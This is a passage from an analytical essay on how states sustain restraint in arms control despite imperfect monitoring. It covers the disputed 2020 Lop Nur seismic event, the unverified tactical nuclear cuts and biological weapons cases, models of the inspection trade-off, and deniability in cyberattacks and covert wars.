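Even this range is too narrow. Both relations come from much larger explosions, and nobody has published a yield for a known test at Lop Nur small enough to check them. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude is quite possible for such a faint signal, and it would change the first estimate by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. The amount of decoupling is also a guess. A state planning to cheat can't be sure beforehand how well its cavity will muffle the blast either.

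### Why nobody can see zero

The test-ban treaty sets no minimum size for the explosions it bans. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, which is known as the zero-yield standard. But Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, told NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it permits small chain reactions. If he is right, a government could believe its tests complied with the treaty while a rival believed they broke it.

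Better seismometers cannot distinguish a permitted subcritical experiment from a forbidden hydronuclear one. The fission energy released in a subcritical experiment is comparable to that of a tenth of a milligram of TNT, according to SWP. A hydronuclear experiment may release far more, but still less than the chemical explosive that compresses the plutonium, so from a distance both look like the same small chemical explosion.

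Governments could instead ban only tests large enough to identify, for example those above 500 tonnes. That would be easier to monitor, but it would lose the simplicity that Schelling saw as an advantage of "no gas". Governments would also argue about whether tests had exceeded the limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to SWP, accusations of cheating helped delay the treaty's entry into force until 1990.

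The zero-yield standard still offers some protection because the smallest tests, which are the hardest to detect, are also the least useful. According to the National Academies study, a test barely above the threshold for a chain reaction would help with safety, some problems in computer codes and some simple fission designs. Yields up to 100 tons could help a state develop low-yield bombs without the fusion fuel that boosts modern warheads. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state could begin to improve and validate more advanced designs. Larger tests are therefore more tempting but also more likely to be detected. Decoupling weakens this protection because it lets a state carry out a larger, more useful test while producing the signal of a smaller one.

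### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang calls the speech the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty it signed, though the State Department had voiced suspicions before. In 2019 it said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", and in its 2020 report it complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to data from its seismic sensors, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute.

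China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing. It urged Washington to recommit to the five powers' moratorium.

Yeaw, the State Department official who had complained about New START, gave more of the evidence on 17 February. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, which ThePrint identifies as the CTBTO's PS23, had recorded the event at 09:18 GMT. Malay Mail reported that Yeaw ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. When NPR asked whether the government had other intelligence, he declined to answer (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

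The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test at that time. After Yeaw's talk, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The two statements are compatible because the network can record an event without identifying it. Floyd said that both events were far below 500 tonnes and that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

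Independent reviews did not resolve the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region with compressional waves that were strong compared with its shear waves, as one would expect from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Before Yeaw gave his details, Lewis had also looked at public seismic data and found no sign of an explosive test near the site. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, found no indicators of a test that day. It did not treat this as proof of innocence, because a state hiding a decoupled test would also try to hide the work from satellites.

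SWP makes the fullest public case for taking the charge seriously. It argues that a decoupled yield of 200 to 400 tons is too large for a permitted experiment, and that the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing. The first argument is largely circular, because the yield reaches hundreds of tons only if the explosion was decoupled. If it was not, the signal fits 5 or 10 tonnes of explosive, which could be chemical.

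The distance between the two events weakens the second argument. Floyd's coordinates put them about 59 kilometres apart, whereas an explosion and the collapse of its cavity would happen in the same place. Locations for such faint events may be wrong by a wide margin, so the distance does not rule out a collapse, but the public data offer little support for one. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive.

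Even if China did set off a nuclear explosion, its purpose would be unclear. Panda described a relatively benign possibility, in which China tests whether a weapon is safe from accidental detonation. A weapon that failed this test could produce a much larger explosion than planned. SWP thinks a test of a new warhead design is more plausible, partly because China is expanding its arsenal quickly and has little test data of its own.

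The available evidence supports suspicion of a test but falls well short of proving one. Washington may have better evidence that it will not publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. China would struggle to prove that no test took place in a tunnel six years ago. Inspectors could look for physical traces, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. Kommersant reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, at a site where the organisers had planted clues.

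Some suspicious tremors cause no lasting dispute. After two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024, people on social media claimed that Iran had secretly tested a bomb. Rudaw reports that Floyd rejected the claim. A false alarm is easier to dispel when the network's data are clear and no government has based a policy on it.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

The American threat to test came before the public charge. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this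 up, and the energy secretary soon played the announcement down.

Yeaw clarified the order in February. He said the United States would not return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, but that "equal basis" meant responding to a standard China and Russia had set. The country would not remain at "an intolerable disadvantage", he said, and he called the test-ban treaty a fig leaf if its monitors could not detect low-yield tests. His complaint about monitoring has some merit, since a rival could be learning from tests too small to identify.

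The United States has since worked on lowering the threshold. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site to study the signals from a decoupled blast. Its researchers recorded ground motion, infrasound and electromagnetic signals, and took samples to track tracer materials released in the explosion. An NNSA official, Matthew Napoli, said that the cavity was 1,000 feet underground, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The data should help analysts recognise a muffled explosion, but they cannot make every breach of the zero-yield limit detectable. In its announcement, the NNSA also treated the Chinese test of 2020 as an established American finding. Nine days later Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said that nobody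 had independently confirmed it.

Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna, answered the American threat in November 2026 by telling Kommersant that Russia would respond in kind if the United States or another state tested. He also denied that Washington had any proof against Russia or China, and urged nuclear states to keep strictly to their moratoria. On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*, which analyses the declaration's nuclear language, mentions no pledge on testing.

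No state is known to have carried out a nuclear test since North Korea did in 2017. The October 2025 order had not led to an American explosion by late November 2026. SWP cites a planning directive under which even a basic test would take six to ten months to prepare, and a fully instrumented test would take two to three years.

Governments have therefore refrained from tests that everyone would notice, but suspicion remains about tests that nobody can identify. A government that wants to keep the moratorium can dismiss an ambiguous tremor as too weak a reason to abandon it, while one that wants to leave can call the same tremor a breach. The American exit clause could give the latter a legal justification. China says the charge is a pretext, and American officials say they are responding to real cheating. The public evidence is not enough to settle who is right, but the charge can affect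 policy even if it is never proved.

A low-yield American test would also be a poor way to restore equality, because nobody outside China knows the size of the alleged Chinese one. If the Americans muffled theirs as well, China and Russia would have to guess its yield. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports a warning from the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, that any resumption of testing could trigger reciprocal tests and an arms race. Lewis told NPR that he saw "no real stopping point" once states began carrying out bigger and bigger tests.

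## Restraint that neither side could check

In the dispute over Lop Nur, both sides at least had a seismic recording to argue about. Governments had much less evidence of whether their rivals were keeping promises to scrap battlefield nuclear weapons, stop making material for bombs, and give up biological weapons.

### The tactical nuclear cuts of 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, the shells and short-range missiles meant for battlefield use. Under normal circumstances, it would also stop carrying tactical weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev promised to eliminate all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships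 and submarines. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin repeated these promises for Russia and pledged to eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its anti-aircraft warheads and half of its air-delivered weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists these pledges and what became of them.

The pledges were politically but not legally binding, the researcher Eli Corin notes, and provided for no inspections. Gorbachev had also proposed talks on a binding and verifiable treaty, but the United States was not prepared for them, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. Bush acted partly because he feared the Kremlin would lose control of its weapons as the Soviet Union broke up, and a treaty would have taken time.

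The American cuts were fairly easy to follow. In mid-1992, Bush (1992) reported in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that all the planned withdrawals were complete, and the United States finished destroying the weapons in 2003. The Soviet cuts were harder to follow because outsiders did not know how many weapons the Soviet Union had to begin with. Estimates of its tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, a gap almost twice as large as the American tactical force overseas. Outsiders could learn little from a promise to destroy half of a category if they did not know how many weapons it contained.

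Russia had planned to finish destroying warheads by 2000. In 1999 it said it had finished with some categories and "almost" finished with the rest, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. In 2002 it moved the date to 2004, blaming a lack of money. It reported its cuts as shares, without giving absolute numbers. A Russian general said in 2007 that the cuts had reached 50 per cent in the air force, 60 per cent in the missile defence troops and 30 per cent on nuclear submarines. The submarine figure is slightly below the one-third cut that Yeltsin had promised, though the two may not cover the same weapons.

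The State Department complained in June 2005 that Russia had "failed to state publicly the status" of its artillery shells, anti-aircraft warheads, mines and naval aviation weapons. The complaint did not show that any particular weapon still existed. The department's 2017 compliance report left it out, although the Arms Control Association wrote that year that Washington still considered the destruction incomplete. By then outsiders estimated Russia's tactical arsenal at about 1,850 weapons, 85 to 91 per cent below the estimates for 1991. Russia had probably done most of what it promised, but outsiders could not tell whether it had done everything.

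The United States nevertheless completed its own cuts, and in 2010 it went further by retiring the navy's nuclear cruise missile. In 2018, however, the Trump administration called for a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, citing Russia's larger tactical arsenal. In Senate testimony in March 2026, DiNanno (2026) said the hope that New START would lead to limits on Russian tactical weapons "did not hold up well".

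### The halt in making fissile material

Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known together as fissile material. Between 1992 and 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France each declared that they had stopped making it for weapons. Outside experts think China stopped around 1990, but China has never formally said so. In 2022 it objected when other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty wanted to call for a moratorium.

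Production of fissile material is hard to disguise because the plants are usually large, few and slow, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). The purpose of production is much easier to hide. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes an American official who wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear plant, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". Russia kept three plutonium reactors running for more than a decade after its declaration because they heated nearby towns. It promised not to use any of the plutonium in weapons, but the reactors would have looked the same from outside if it had broken that promise.

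Current doubts about China raise the same difficulty. China is building fast reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, and plants to separate that plutonium from used fuel. The first of two large reactors at Xiapu reportedly started up in 2023. Outside analysts have estimated that one such reactor could make enough plutonium for about 50 warheads a year. China calls the programme civilian, but after 2017 it stopped sending the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voluntary yearly figures on its civilian plutonium. As a recognised nuclear power, it does not have to open these plants to IAEA inspectors.

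China also has a motive to make more plutonium for weapons. Independent estimates put its military stock at about 2.9 tonnes, enough for roughly 700 warheads at 4 kilograms each. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and has said that China will probably use the new plants to supply plutonium for them. No public evidence shows that any of the new plutonium has gone into a weapon. If some did, China could reply that it had never promised to keep it out of weapons. The United States has not resumed production in response. It still has tens of tonnes of plutonium from the Cold War, so making more would gain it little.

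### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a binding treaty rather than a tacit understanding, but in practice it gave its members little more assurance than an exchange of promises. It had no inspectors, and a state that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height, the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites. Former officials have described plants that could produce tonnes of anthrax.

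In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but some Western scientists found it plausible because anthrax can spread through meat. Foreign governments knew people had died but could not establish that a weapon had killed them.

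The American and British governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The Biological Weapons Convention had then been in force for fourteen years. Both governments kept this from the public and pressed Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet sites. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia agreed that year to further visits but never opened its military biological laboratories. In 2018 it was still the only country that the State Department's compliance report covered under the convention, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019).

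### Why the other side kept holding back

The United States did not resume making biological weapons after Sverdlovsk, after Pasechnik's defection or after Yeltsin's admission. The worked example in the second section would not predict this, because it assumes that a detected breach ends restraint for good. An August 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, blames Washington's attachment to negotiations. It argues that American governments are reluctant to confront violators and keep complying long after their opponents have stopped. But in 1984 the Reagan administration openly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the biological convention, and it still did not resume production.

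A better explanation is that the United States saw little use in biological weapons. President Nixon gave them up before the convention existed and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. A Soviet breach could have hurt the United States badly in a war, but American anthrax would not have prevented that. The United States likewise had its own reasons to get rid of nuclear artillery shells, whatever Russia did with its own. Much of this was therefore not tacit restraint in the strict sense. Such an arrangement survives undetected cheating only because one side never needed the other to comply.

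Secrecy did more harm on the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. The United States had kept its promise for two decades, but because it could not convince Soviet officials of this, its compliance gave them no reason to stop.

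These cases cannot show how often hidden cheating occurs, because cheating that was never exposed would look like successful restraint. The Soviet programme is known because an insider defected and the government collapsed.

### Why states do not simply let inspectors in

Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspections that could verify a limit on arms, even when both sides would gain from the limit, because the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side win a war.

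In their model, one state can try to arm in secret in any period, at a cost k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and the new weapons then become known to everyone. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. A deal saves the two sides S in total by avoiding arming and conflict, and the rival can offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the state would be newly armed than caught and punished, and d is again the weight on the next period. A deal without inspectors is possible if

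d[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain from new weapons, minus their cost. As in the worked example, monitoring must be better when the gain from cheating is larger or the weapon is quicker to build.

Inspectors raise τ, but they may also discover where the state's other forces are and how weak they are. If they discover enough, the rival does better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it tempts the rival to break the deal. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two states make no deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only compliance, however large the temptation. In the worked example, by contrast, no monitoring could offset a large enough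 temptation. The results differ because, with perfect monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's model, the rival responds to cheating exactly as it would have responded to arming without a deal, so the cheater gains no head start.

Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and guarding Saddam. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and on captured recordings he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials read the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted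 them in full and the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. That is probably too strong, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied by proof that he had disarmed.

Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspectors because ships took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They thought limits on armies and aircraft would require inspection, and they reached no agreement on either. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and its naval minister did not want others to see "the bareness of the cupboard".

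The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, but then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one production site, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

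Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. They also assume that a state will reveal a successful new weapon in order to bargain with it. But the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons secret for years, so its cheating could succeed without triggering a response.

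### When civilian and military work look alike

How much access inspectors need, and how much else they learn from it, depends partly on two properties of the technology that Vaynman and Volpe identify. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses by the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Inspectors need more access when these uses are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely both use it, the more inspectors learn about other things once they have access.

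| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits with few or restricted inspections: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspection that states can accept: nuclear fuel production | Usually no agreement: cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

They applied this scheme to 24 weapons technologies, splitting some by period to give 29 cases. Civilian nuclear plants can make bomb material, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed close inspection. States could accept it because inspecting a power reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw that inspection could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not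 building a bomb.

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to check between 1964 and the early 1970s. In 1964 Washington proposed a freeze but wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch facilities for both. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this change, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the growing difference between the rockets. The two explanations are hard to separate, because silos helped identify missiles only if satellites could photograph them.

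In biotechnology, the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. To find out which, inspectors must look inside laboratories that also hold trade secrets and defensive research. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies and biodefence work.

The convention is the only agreement in Vaynman and Volpe's worst category, and they count it as support for their theory because it has never had working verification. The theory is hard to refute if both a missing agreement and a weak one confirm it. The category also has only five cases, which Vaynman and Volpe coded themselves. They acknowledge that politics matters too. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible, according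 to New Books Network's summary. The tactical nuclear cuts fit that argument well, since Bush and Gorbachev announced them within three months of the Soviet Union's collapse.

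## Deniability: when the act is seen but nobody owns it

Before a state can punish anyone for damage it has noticed, it has to decide that the damage was no accident, work out who caused it, and judge whether an accusation is worth making. The guilty state can escape punishment if any of these steps fails, and it will usually try to make one fail.

### From effect to accusation

The victim must first notice an effect. Otherwise, it keeps holding back alone, as the United States did for years while the Soviet Union made biological weapons.

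Next, the victim has to recognise the effect as somebody's doing. When the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage from within. An attacker whose work looks like an accident is as safe as one whose work goes unnoticed. A victim can also mistakenly blame a rival. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the intruders were hackers hired by the Michigan Democratic Party to simulate a Russian attack. American retaliation would have punished Russia for something it had not done.

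The victim must then identify the attacker, and can get it wrong. In 1998 the US Defense Department traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi, blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Such an error weakens restraint because the guilty party escapes and an innocent state learns that holding back will not protect it. Even a correct trace may lead only to a person or a building, without showing who gave the orders. After attacks overwhelmed Estonia's internet in 2007, Estonia blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The only person held responsible was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity, who paid a fine (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017, *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*). Some governments refuse to argue over who gave the orders. In 2008 Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable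 for every attack from Gaza, including rockets fired by another group.

A victim that is sure of the culprit may still lack evidence it can show others. Outside experts doubted the American claim that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures in 2014 until the FBI released more evidence. Without such evidence, retaliation may look to other states like an unprovoked breach.

If the accused state denies the act, it is hard for the two governments to discuss where the limit now lies, because one of them says there is nothing to discuss. But the denial also helps the rule by keeping the breach from setting a legal precedent. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who has argued that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as state practice, from which customary international law develops.

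Finally, the victim chooses whether to accuse and punish the culprit. If it does neither, the earlier work will not deter the next breach.

In the formulas of the second section, p is the chance that a breach ends restraint, so it depends on this sequence. An admission is not necessary, so five stages remain: noticing the effect, recognising it as deliberate, finding the right culprit, producing evidence and deciding to respond. If each stage has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, p is 0.59. In the worked example, that is enough to sustain restraint at a temptation of 10, which requires 0.39, but not at 15, which requires 0.67. If each stage has only an 80% chance, p falls to 0.33 and restraint fails at 10 as well. A victim willing to retaliate without convincing anyone else can skip producing evidence, which raises p to 0.41, just enough to sustain restraint at 10.

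### How one aggressive state gives others cover

With only two rivals, a victim that is sure it was attacked usually knows who did it. Baliga and colleagues model one defender and several possible attackers. In each round, at most one attacker gets a chance to strike, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which may miss an attack, indicate one that never happened or point to the wrong attacker.

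The defender gains y by punishing a guilty attacker and loses 1 − y by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only if the chance that its suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. If y is a quarter, it has to be more than 75 per cent sure. Each attacker compares its gain from striking with the extra risk of retaliation that striking brings. The risk of being punished for another state's attack or a false alarm does not deter it, because it runs that risk even if it holds back.

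Suppose two states' attacks leave identical traces, and both attack equally often. After an attack, the probability that either state is responsible is one half. If one starts attacking three times as often, the probability for the other falls to a quarter. The defender is now less likely to punish the quieter state for any given attack, so that state attacks more often too, although its aims have not changed. In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others never attack less, and all of them can end up attacking more.

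A state that holds back for fear of being identified can stop holding back because a third country has become more aggressive, even if that country has done it no harm. Threatening only the worst offenders is weak for the same reason. Baliga and colleagues criticise the American defence strategy of 2018 for concentrating on China and Russia. If lesser powers can hack the United States safely, they will do it more, and each new intrusion will be harder to pin on China or Russia.

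Attackers can also deliberately make their attacks look like another state's. According to American officials, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. An extension of the model predicts that attackers will imitate states with a reputation for aggression. It also predicts that they will prefer to imitate states whose attacks are usually easy to detect and identify, because a trail leading to such a state is more convincing.

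### Why better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues use an invented example to show how a defender can do worse after improving its detection. Iran faces two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. Two thirds of Israeli attacks and one third of Saudi attacks leave trace A. The remaining third of Saudi attacks leave trace B, which Israeli attacks never leave. Trace A makes Iran 76 per cent sure that Israel is to blame, and trace B makes it certain that Saudi Arabia is. Iran therefore retaliates after either trace, which deters each country from the attacks that would gain it least.

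Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these leave trace B. At the old rates of attack, there is now only a 38 per cent chance that trace B came from a Saudi attack, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees that trace. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that leave trace A are then Saudi, and Iran's confidence that trace A came from an Israeli attack falls to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

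| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 33% | 0% |
| Israeli opportunities that lead to an attack | 80% | 100% |
| Saudi opportunities that lead to an attack | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of an attack in a given round | 43% | 67% |

Seeking too much certainty can also hurt a defender. In a second example, the United States suspects North Korea whenever an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, though some of these alarms are false. It retaliates after two thirds of all alarms, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they find in a quarter of its attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find the code. When they don't, the alarm is more likely to be false than before, so the United States retaliates only a third of the time. As a result, North Korea now attacks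 a third of the time instead of a quarter.

Other improvements always help in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks that are easy to attribute. A defender may even gain by failing to detect attacks it would not have punished anyway, because detecting them would only add to its doubts about the others.

The two examples in which better information backfires require attackers to know how good the defender's detection is. If they did not, better information could only help the defender. It is reasonable to assume that attackers know this about a sensor network that a government advertises, but less so about a secret intercept.

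The defender does better if it can commit in advance to retaliating more readily after some signals than it would want to at the time. But it should sometimes retaliate less after the most ambiguous signals, because once the policy has deterred many attacks, a larger share of the doubtful alarms will be false. Baliga and colleagues also find that a new, milder form of retaliation can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure of the culprit may choose it over a more painful one.

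### When a victim gains by staying silent

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knows the culprit gains by retaliating. Edwards and colleagues, including Robert Axelrod, who wrote *The Evolution of Cooperation*, drop that assumption. In their "blame game", one player decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker. Blame includes any accompanying punishment.

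An attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain of g. Blaming one that isn't vulnerable costs the victim C, because it has revealed that it can do nothing or has invited a further blow. Silence costs n, perhaps because the public is angry. Let v be the probability the victim assigns to the attacker being vulnerable. Blame then brings vg − (1−v)C on average and silence brings −n, so the victim should blame if

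v > (C−n)/(g+C)

With g at 2, C at 4 and n at 1, the victim should speak up if it thinks the attacker is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If public anger raises n, the penalty for silence, to 3, the victim should speak up even if it puts that probability at only 17 per cent. For the same reason, a government may accuse a rival that it does not expect to hurt. The United States publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, though President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect on Moscow.

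A victim that knows the attacker is not vulnerable should blame the attacker only if silence would do more harm than an empty accusation. Israel bombed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone name Israel. When China halted exports of rare earths to make Japan release a fishing captain, Japan made no direct accusation. In Edwards and colleagues' reading, both victims knew who was responsible but had no good response, so an accusation would only have made them look weak.

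In the model by Edwards and colleagues, an attacker that is not vulnerable to blame always attacks, however well the victim can trace it. A vulnerable attacker facing a confident victim attacks only if its gain exceeds the harm from blame. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution, and should instead try to make attacks less rewarding or blame more painful. Their model does not fully support this conclusion. A vulnerable attacker may strike because it thinks the victim probably does not know enough to respond, and may hold back if the victim visibly improves its attribution. Edwards and colleagues also say that stability could increase if both sides got better at tracing attacks.

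The model is also hard to test because nobody can measure how much making an accusation would have hurt Syria. Syria's silence is treated as evidence that the harm would have been great, and that harm is then used to explain the silence. The model is more useful as a list of reasons why a government might identify the culprit and still do nothing. The danger for restraint is that the attacker correctly concludes that the government won't respond, and attacks again.

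### Soviet pilots in the Korean War

A victim may also keep quiet because it shares an interest with the attacker. Carson (2018), in *Secret Wars*, argues that governments hide their part in foreign wars, and sometimes a rival's part as well, to stop those wars from growing. He calls this collusion, though it is mostly tacit. He developed the idea in an earlier article on Korea, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), where he treats secrecy as a way to create lasting limits.

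From late 1950, Soviet airmen fought Americans over North Korea. The Soviet Union sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to air combat and anti-aircraft units, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). To disguise the airmen, it put North Korean markings on their aircraft and gave each man a Chinese pseudonym, according to a book review in The Washington Times (2003). They were supposed to speak Chinese on the radio, or Korean according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*. Pilots who knew no Korean carried a list of common messages spelled out in Cyrillic letters. This proved impractical in combat, and their commanders gradually relaxed the rules.

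American intelligence saw through the disguise. Analysts who had listened to ground controllers instructing enemy pilots concluded that Soviet airmen were flying about three quarters of the MiG-15s in combat, the CIA (1952) reported that July. But the US government kept this secret. Paul Nitze, who then ran policy planning at the State Department, later explained that the public would have demanded retaliation and "we did not want war with the Soviets", according to an article on the website Korean War Educator.

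Nitze's explanation matches the first of two ways Carson thinks secrecy limits a war, which is by protecting leaders on both sides from people at home who would insist on hitting back. The second is by signalling intentions to the rival. A government that sends pilots but disguises them shows that it cares about the outcome but does not want an open confrontation. Because this second effect depends on what the rival sees, it can continue after the press has exposed the secret, as long as the government refuses to confirm it.

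Korea also supports Carson's argument. The Soviet pilots had orders not to fly over United Nations lines or the sea, where the Americans might have captured them if they were shot down. The need for secrecy therefore probably helped to keep them away from the front. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable that an intervention can stay covert only if it stays fairly small. China could not have driven the Americans back with a force small enough to hide, so it intervened openly, though it called its soldiers volunteers.

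The evidence for Carson's theory is good but has limits. John Schuessler, another reviewer, counts 12 of Carson's 16 interventions in which the theory correctly explains both the decision and the reasoning behind it. But none of the four wars covered by Carson's longest case studies grew into a general war between the great powers, so we can't tell from them how often secrecy fails to prevent one. Schuessler adds that the great powers could tolerate losing these wars, and he doubts that the pattern would hold in a conflict over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks, a third reviewer, suspects that dictatorships may be both more willing to take military risks and better able to keep secrets, in which case fear of escalation would explain less than it seems to. Carson replied that very different kinds of governments use covert intervention.

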